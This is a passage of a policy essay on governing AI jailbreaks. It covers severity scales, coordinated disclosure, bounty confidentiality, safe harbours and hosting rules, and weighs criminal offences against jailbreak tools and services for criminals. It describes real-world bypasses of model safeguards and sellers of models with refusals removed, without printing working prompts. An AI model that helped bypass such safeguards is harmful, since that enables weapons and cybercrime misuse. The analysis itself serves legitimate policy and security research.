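Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or hours of autonomous work. It is a useful addition because an autonomous model can do much more harm than a single reply. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5, it jailbroke single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the method to longer autonomous work, which showed that the distinction is real. Anthropic's draft could cover some of this under capability gain, but an assessor might overlook it.

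CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, grade it and decide when the public could hear about it. The grade would determine the response, which could range from a patch to identity checks or a shutdown. With such a process, officials in June could have tried the bypass on GPT-5.5 before deciding that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous. But the agencies would have difficulty delaying publication if a researcher refused to wait, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech in advance. Foreign researchers may also be unwilling to send a working jailbreak to the NSA.

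### Revision and adoption since July

The draft has gained some support, but no one seems to have adopted it as a binding standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed it in August and called for similar scales for other dangers. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *The AI Security Landscape*).

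The Forum's system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The new proposal probably developed from the July draft, since Anthropic and its three named partners all belong to the Forum. It brings OpenAI and Meta into the discussion, but it is still a proposal, and no government appears to have promised to consult a jailbreak's score before acting.

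Even a widely adopted severity scale would capture only part of what makes a jailbreak urgent. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with two other systems that security teams use alongside CVSS. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams needed these additions because a severe flaw that nobody exploits can be less urgent than a moderate one under attack, and the same is likely true of jailbreaks.

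### Disclosure when there is no complete fix

Coordinated disclosure is easier for jailbreaks in one respect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update a classifier for all its customers at once, whereas a software maker has to wait for users to install a patch.

It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. A classifier may block the reported method but miss a variation, so a researcher who agrees to publish after the fix has no clear date to wait for. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic had its new classifier working within about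 two weeks, which supports their view to some extent.

They propose that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms once the company has a fix or an agreed period has passed. The full prompts and the harmful answers would stay confidential. This seems a reasonable compromise, because other developers could learn what kind of weakness to look for without the public getting a ready-made jailbreak. But independent researchers could not reproduce the result or check whether the fix worked, so some of them would need private access to the details.

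Another difference is that one method may work on several companies' models. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and the first announcement of a fix may prompt attackers to try the method on other companies' models. The finder should therefore tell all the affected companies at the same time, and the companies should agree on a publication date.

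Software companies have had a coordinator for reports of flaws since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports and passing them to every affected maker. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a dedicated organisation that would also grade jailbreaks, pay finders from a fund supported by the companies, and publish how long fixes took. The companies can already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders cannot see how much they do so.

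These disclosure norms do not work well for open-weight models. The developer can improve the next version but cannot update the copies people have already downloaded. A private report gives the developer time to warn users or delay a release, but waiting longer to publish the jailbreak does not make those copies safer.

### Bounties and confidentiality

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred them from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, answers,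 findings and communications.

Some confidentiality is necessary, since a prompt that produces weapons instructions is dangerous until the company blocks it. Permanent silence is harder to defend, because it prevents the public from learning how often safeguards fail and may stop a researcher from warning a second company that the same method works on its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore allow reports to governments and other affected developers. They quote Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's first bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

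Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Submitters can also tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the channel does not pay for findings, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. An unpaid channel therefore solves only part of that problem.

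Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google suggests using its products' feedback buttons, which offer no way to explain a method. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

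Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this debate. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers and might get work from a new clearinghouse. Their descriptions of the programmes are specific enough to check, but their view that developers play down severity to protect their reputations is harder to verify. Gleave reports that the companies dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own timetable for fixes, even though FAR.AI has good contacts there.

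### Safe harbours

Many companies' safe harbours apply only to work within the scope of their security programmes. If a programme excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may exclude them too, and the company's usage policy still forbids probing for harmful answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this uncertainty keeps some people from reporting jailbreaks.

A bounty offers a researcher a possible payment in exchange for secrecy, while a safe harbour can also protect someone who was never accepted into the bounty or whose report the company rejected. A safe harbour for jailbreak research would need to state plainly that testing safeguards is allowed, how much harmful material a researcher may generate to demonstrate a jailbreak, and whether the company will restore an account that its automated systems close.

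One company's promise does not cover another company's model, even if the researcher tests the same prompt on both. In a prosecution, the promise would at least be evidence that the company had authorised the work, which would make many charges hard to prove.

### What code-hosting sites allow

Researchers also depend on the sites where they publish. In March 2021 GitHub, the largest such site for software, removed a researcher's exploit for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, while attackers were breaking into Exchange servers around the world. Microsoft owns GitHub, and critics complained that its site was suppressing research into its product. GitHub replied that the code was for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were exploiting.

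That June, after public consultation, GitHub changed its rules. It now explicitly permits dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware. If people are abusing dual-use material very widely, GitHub may restrict a particular copy to disrupt an ongoing attack. It usually does so by requiring users to log in, and removes the material only as a last resort. Authors can appeal.

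This policy avoids the main difficulty of a purpose test because GitHub can wait for evidence of an attack and does not have to decide what an exploit is for. But by the time GitHub restricts the code, others may already have copied it.

GitHub's policy fits jailbreak tools less well. A testing library such as garak looks like an ordinary dual-use security tool, but the policy defines technical harm by effects such as data loss, physical damage and system failures. A prompt that gets a chatbot to give weapons instructions might not directly cause any of these, so GitHub would have to rely on its other rules. Attacks in progress are also much harder for a host to see, because users type jailbreaks into private conversations on another company's servers. The AI company would have to tell the host that people were misusing a particular file.

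The same issue arises with altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Deleting a model there does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Who would follow these norms

Each norm applies to different people, and each leaves someone free to ignore it.

| Norm | Who has to follow it | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity scale | Companies that commit to using it | Other developers, and governments that have not agreed to it |
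| Coordinated disclosure | Nobody, unless they agree to terms | Anyone willing to accept criticism from colleagues |
| Bounty confidentiality terms | Researchers who sign them | People outside the programme |
| Company safe harbour | The company that makes the promise | Other companies and prosecutors |
| Hosting-site rules | People who use the site | Anyone who publishes elsewhere |

Criminals would ignore all of these norms, though a host could delete their files anyway. The forum member who posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude had no reason to tell Anthropic first. The same goes for Boko Haram, a terrorist group that reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. The norms could still make their work harder if honest researchers found the same methods earlier and companies blocked them.

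Skilled hobbyists and independent researchers who want credit are the more promising group to influence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers already prefer posting on the social network X to signing a bounty's confidentiality agreement. A company can change that preference by answering reports, paying for good ones and letting people publish after a fixed period. Confidentiality terms with no end date reinforce it, because the people most willing to cooperate have to give up the most.

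Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum leave a bigger gap. In June, neither xAI nor any Chinese company was a member, and a small group that alters an open-weight model has little reason to join. Shared reporting could still help Forum members protect their services, but a customer whose request they block can turn to a model from a developer that takes no reports.

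## Whether a law against jailbreak tools would work

A criminal law applies to people who never agreed to it, which is its main advantage over the norms for disclosing jailbreaks. No legislature seems to have passed, or even seriously considered, an offence aimed specifically at jailbreak tools. Drafters could borrow from the laws on hacking tools, but jailbreak tools differ from hacking tools in ways that affect how a ban would have to be worded and how much it could achieve.

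### How jailbreak tools differ from hacking tools

A jailbreak tool may be a few paragraphs of ordinary language. People can retype it from a screenshot, and in the United States it has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than most software. Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to share an encryption method he had developed as an academic project, and in 1996 a federal trial court agreed with him that source code is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the case set no binding precedent, but they expect courts to protect academic research on AI. They think the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat before it could classify such research as secret. They doubt that a model's parameters have the same protection. If they are right, Congress could restrict an altered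 model more easily than a prompt.

AI companies can also change their safeguards for every user at once, whereas a software exploit keeps working until people install the patch. Anthropic blocked the June bypass of Fable 5 in about two weeks, so a trial two years later would be about a method that no longer worked. The threat of prosecution might still deter the next supplier, but a company cannot block a method it does not know about, and public tools are one way it learns of such methods.

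Different people often discover similar jailbreaks. FAR.AI found that combining simple public techniques can produce many universal jailbreaks, so suppressing one author's collection would leave many similar ones available. This is less true of well-defended models, for which a universal jailbreak may be very hard to find. If only one person has found one, stopping that person from selling it could matter a good deal.

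Finally, a criminal can skip the jailbreak and use an altered open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI reported a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Even a ban that kept every jailbreak of a closed model away from criminals would therefore delay most of them by months, as long as developers keep releasing open-weight models. The delay would matter most just after a company released a model with a dangerous new ability.

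### The nearest bills and laws

Most recent proposals put the burden on AI developers. According to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That draft would override state AI laws, which might stop states from trying their own bans on jailbreak tools.

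The June bypass of Fable 5 influenced at least one bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them, suspend them or shut them down. The Next Web reported that the sponsors cited the bypass. Their bill would fine developers without a kill switch up to $2 million a day, but it exempts red-team tests in controlled conditions. The sponsors evidently saw the bypass as a reason to regulate models rather than the people who test them.

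Britain's House of Lords voted in March 2026 to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The law firm RPC saw no immediate risk for developers (*Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026).

The American bill closest to a ban on jailbreaking is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, Representative Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to a larger bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken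 terms that forbid such training.

The bill would not apply to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware, because that person is not training a model. It might apply to a European university that collected thousands of jailbroken answers, against the chatbot company's terms, to train a filter that recognises jailbreaks. The filter is arguably "another AI model", and any foreigner who carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern". The Commerce Department could then put the university on a public list for up to five years, and the president could freeze its American assets.

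The bill cleverly lets officials infer a person's purpose from the volume and pattern of their requests, from coordinated use of several accounts, and from how the timing fits another model's development. An AI company can see all of this in its own records. The same approach would do little against someone who publishes a jailbreak tool, because the publisher may never send the company a request.

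Huizenga's text would also allow sanctions against foreign businesses that knowingly sell or broker accounts to entities of concern that a model's location rules would otherwise keep out. It exempts companies that only disguise users' locations so that people in China can read the open internet.

Vietnam has gone further with an AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026, which VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) translates in full. Article 7 prohibits developing, providing or using an AI system to commit illegal acts, which would seem to cover a subscription service for criminals. It also forbids "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the mechanisms for human oversight, intervention and control that the law provides for. A prosecutor might argue that a jailbreak disables a control mechanism, but the wording fits an emergency stop better than a model's refusals, which work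 without human involvement. The article warns against using research or testing as an opportunity to break the law, and it gives testers no exemption.

China's Ministry of Public Security published a 68-article draft law on cybercrime on 31 January 2026. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the draft as not yet enacted. Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, objects that the draft would outlaw privacy tools based on their function, regardless of intent, and give the state control over the discovery of software flaws. A ban on jailbreak tools that also disregarded intent would apply to both a testing library and a criminal's prompt collection.

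### Five possible offences and controls

A purpose-based offence would ban tools made or adapted primarily for a forbidden purpose, but that purpose is harder to choose than it was for hacking tools. A ban on tools made to bypass safeguards would cover garak and every similar library, because they exist to test whether safeguards can be bypassed. Limiting the offence to tools made for crime would protect testers, but it would also exclude most of the prompts that criminals use, since a prompt rarely shows what its author wanted. Prosecutors could then win convictions mainly against sellers who advertised a criminal purpose.

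An offence based on intention would hardly need to define the tool. It could cover any text, program, model or service, and the case would depend on what the supplier intended. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two American prosecutions that show how this works. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried many prostitution adverts, rewrote customers' adverts and coached customers on getting past moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and three more were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

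The article finds three signs of intention in these cases: help that is detailed and tailored, help that mainly benefits criminals, and a business built around criminals. A reseller that offers an assistant for "identity construction" looks like Backpage. A university that posts the same library for everyone looks more like FedEx, even if it knows that some users are criminals. The university would mostly lose that protection if legislators copied Britain's offence of supplying a tool while believing it is likely to be used in a crime.

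A trafficking ban modeled on copyright law would forbid supplying anything designed primarily to bypass a safeguard, whatever the supplier intended. Legislators could avoid the Register of Copyrights' doubts about section 1201 by defining "safeguard" directly, but they would still have to decide how well a safeguard must work before the law protects it. If the ban covered only effective safeguards, every defendant could argue that the jailbreak's success proved the safeguard ineffective, while covering all safeguards could give a company legal protection for a filter that barely worked.

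This ban would presumably let AI companies sue, as section 1201 lets copyright owners do. A company can act faster than a prosecutor, as Microsoft did against Storm-2139, but it could also sue a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Any exemption for testing would have to cover supplying the tools. Otherwise, as with phone jailbreaking, nobody could lawfully supply the tools for testing that was itself legal.

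An export licence would mainly affect companies and universities, which have staff to check such rules. Officials could define a program that generates jailbreaks, but it would be harder to define which paragraphs of text need a licence. Just Security notes that prosecutors in a criminal case may have to prove that an exporter knew the conduct was unlawful. Testing also routinely crosses borders. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5, an American model, and under such a rule might have needed a licence to receive an American colleague's tools. Exempting published tools would again reward researchers for posting them openly, but covering them would require permission to publish, which raises the constitutional problem that Mark and Scher describe.

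The narrowest option is to make it an offence to sell jailbroken access for use in crime. It would not apply to researchers, hobbyists or people who give altered models away. Prosecutors can already charge many of these sellers, for example with fraud if they use stolen keys. Britain's Serious Crime Act 2007 also punishes people who do something capable of assisting an offence, believing that someone will commit it. The new offence would help most against a seller who pays for access, never reads customers' conversations and cannot be tied to any particular crime.

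Nobody has applied any of these laws to jailbreak tools, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on what has happened with hacking tools and booters.

| Law | Can drafters define the object? | Can prosecutors prove the mental element? | Whom would it reach? | Cost to testers | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based offence | Badly, if the tool is text | Mostly against sellers who advertise | Authors and suppliers | High if the purpose is bypassing safeguards, low if it is crime | Little |
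| Intention-based offence | Yes, it can cover anything | Yes, if the supplier helped criminals | Sellers and a few publishers | Low with direct intent, high if belief is enough | Some |
| Trafficking ban | Only with a new definition of a safeguard | There is little to prove | Anyone a company can identify and sue | High | Little |
| Export licence | For programs, but hardly for prompts | Only if the exporter knew the rules | Companies and universities | Moderate | Very little |
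| Selling access for crime | Yes | Often, from how the business works | Commercial services | Very low | Some, probably for weeks or months |

### Why a law might be worth having

The case for a law is strongest where the harm is gravest. Punishing someone after an attack with a biological weapon doesn't help the people it killed. If the attack depended on a jailbreak, the police could have stepped in earlier by acting against the seller. Mark and Scher make a similar argument for restricting dangerous AI models and research before a catastrophe. They are concerned mainly with AI systems that escape human control, but also with misuse by "rogue actors". A law that prevented only a small share of the gravest misuses could still be worth considerable inconvenience.

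Some sellers, such as those offering Kriminal, are also open about what they sell, and like booters they depend on customers and payments that the police can disrupt. Trend Micro's *AI犯罪の実態と将来の見通し*, a report in Japanese, compares these criminals to people who sell bullets instead of making guns, where the bullets are ways to misuse existing models. These sellers have to keep finding new methods as companies block the old ones.

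Supporters can add that companies are often slow to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper, for example, says he got an automatic reply from xAI. While a safeguard stays broken, restricting the spread of the method may be the public's only protection. This is a good reason for researchers to delay publication, but a weaker reason to punish them for publishing, because a company that ignores private reports may respond only to public ones.

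Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and trade secret law are probably not enough against industrial-scale distillation backed by a foreign state. Such distillation is a different problem from jailbreaking, though some of the evasion looks the same.

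### Why critics would punish conduct instead

Maldonado also argues against a broad ban. She supports the model theft bill but wants Congress to regulate "harmful conduct, not the underlying technique". She thinks the bill depends too heavily on terms of service, which differ between companies, change often and forbid much that is harmless. She would punish deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add safe harbours for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

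Her objection applies even more strongly to a ban on bypassing safeguards, because an AI company can change its safeguards overnight. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers stricter after the June bypass. If the law had banned bypassing whatever a company chose to block, a tool for getting answers to routine debugging questions could have become illegal in July without any legislature voting on it. If Anthropic later relaxed the classifiers, the tool would become lawful again. A company may have good reasons to be cautious, but it should not be able to decide what is a crime.

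Vague offences also give a government room to choose whom to prosecute. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) criticises the Chinese draft for this, among other things, and calls the draft a serious threat to human rights. Courts in other countries may be better able to restrain prosecutors, but they can take years to do so. Germany's purpose test, for example, frightened programmers long before judges narrowed it.

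*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a more practical objection. It advises legislators to work out which person or company is best placed to prevent a harm, and warns that restricting offensive capabilities can damage useful ones. For a closed model, the developer can usually prevent misuse most easily, since it controls the safeguards and sees the requests. Legislators who follow this advice would start with duties on developers, as most of the American bills do. Those duties would work better if outsiders could test whether the safeguards held, and a broad ban on jailbreak tools would make that testing harder.

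An altered open-weight model has no such guardian, because neither its developer nor the person who removed its refusals controls the copies. The best remaining candidate is whoever runs the model as a paid service, which is again a reason for a law to target the sale rather than the tool.

### A narrow clause and three cases

A legislature that wanted only the narrowest of the five laws could start with a clause like this one:

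1. A person commits an offence if, as part of a business, they supply or offer access to an AI model, know that someone has bypassed or removed its safeguards, and intend customers to use it to commit a listed crime or help with one.
2. The listed crimes are computer intrusion, fraud, child sexual abuse, and making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
3. Knowing that some customers may commit crimes does not by itself prove this intention.
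4. Giving away text, code or a model for other people to run is not supplying access.

A university that publishes a library of automated jailbreak tests is safe for two separate reasons: it gives away code, and it does not want anyone to commit a crime. The second reason would still apply if the university ran the tests on its own servers and charged companies for the service. Prosecutors would first have to prove that it intended a crime to be committed, so the university would not have to prove a defence.

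The clause also does not cover an anonymous hobbyist who posts a free prompt collection, even if they hope that criminals will use it. This gap is deliberate, because closing it would require courts to infer an unknown author's intention from a page of text and would worry every researcher who publishes prompts. A more troublesome case is someone who sells prompts to criminals by subscription and tells them to use their own accounts. The clause would not cover that person because they supply no access, although a prosecutor might still charge them with assisting a particular crime. Legislators could extend the clause to paid prompts, since it requires intent, but sellers could then give the prompts away and charge for advice.

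The clause fits a criminal subscription service such as Kriminal much better. Kriminal's free plan would not exempt it, because the clause covers anyone who supplies access as part of a business. Prosecutors would need more than its promise of "no guardrails", which might appeal to novelists as well as thieves. Specialised assistants for criminal work, advice to customers and advertising on criminal forums would be better evidence. Trim's AI Pentest Checker would be harder to prosecute, because its name suggests lawful testing and prosecutors would have to show that Trim meant it for break-ins.

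The clause would cover Luciferus if its seller altered Qwen to remove the refusals. But it would not cover a rival who trained a model from scratch without refusals and sold it to the same customers for the same crimes, because nobody had bypassed or removed anything. Drafters could close this gap by deleting the words about safeguards, which may produce a better law than one that specifically bans jailbreak tools. The clause would then cover anyone who sells AI access for a listed crime, much like part of Vietnam's Article 7, and jailbreaking would be only one piece of evidence.

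### A break-even example

A ban helps the public if it prevents more harm than it causes by discouraging people from finding and reporting flaws. Nobody has measured either effect for jailbreak tools, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose criminals use jailbreak tools for 100 misuses a month, each doing the public 1 unit of harm. After a ban, 80 per cent of those misuses still happen because the criminals switch to a substitute, such as an altered open-weight model. The ban therefore prevents 20 misuses, or 20 units of harm. Suppose also that outsiders report 40 flaws a month, and that each report averts 2 units of harm. If the ban stops a quarter of those reports, or 10 a month, it allows 20 units of harm, as much as it prevents.

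In general, the harm the ban prevents is the number of misuses, times the harm each one does, times the share that would not move to a substitute. The harm it causes is the number of flaws found, times the harm each report would avert, times the share of reports that stop. The table keeps misuses at 100, flaws at 40 and the share of reports lost at a quarter, and varies the other values.

| Share moving to a substitute | Cost of each misuse | Harm averted by each report | Saved per month | Lost per month | Net result |
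|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 200 | 20 | +180 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 95% | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | −150 |

Greater severity favours a ban only if it raises the harm from each misuse by a larger factor than the value of each report. If each misuse does ten times as much harm and nothing else changes, the ban's benefits exceed its losses by 180 units. But a report about a jailbreak that unlocks weapons instructions is also worth much more than one about rude jokes. If both values rise tenfold, the benefits and losses are equal again, and a mistake about the substitution rate matters ten times as much.

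Severity can still indirectly determine whether a ban is worthwhile. A criminal who wants a phishing email has many substitutes for a jailbroken model, but someone who wants an ability that only the newest closed model has may have none for several months. A ban on selling access to that ability would do the most good during those months, but outside testers are also most useful then, because the company knows least about how its new model fails.

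The substitution rate would probably rise over time, as it seems to have done after police took down booters. Suppose 60 per cent of misuses move to a substitute in the first month of a ban and 95 per cent in every later month, while the harm the ban causes stays at its original level. The ban does 20 units of net good in the first month and 15 units of net harm in each later month, so it has done more harm than good by the end of the third. Criminals may adapt faster than the lost reports return, especially if the people who made those reports have found other work.

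The share of reports that would stop is just as uncertain. The survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues cannot be used to estimate a monthly rate for one new offence, because it covered all of researchers' experience with many kinds of legal risk.

A narrow offence gives up most of the broad ban's benefit but avoids most of its harm. If only 30 of the 100 misuses depend on paid services for criminals, and 80 per cent of those move to a substitute, the offence saves 6 units. If it deters only 1 per cent of reports, it loses 0.8 units, so the public gains 5.2 units a month, compared with nothing under the broad ban. With 95 per cent substitution, the gain would be only 0.7 units, which might not justify the police work.
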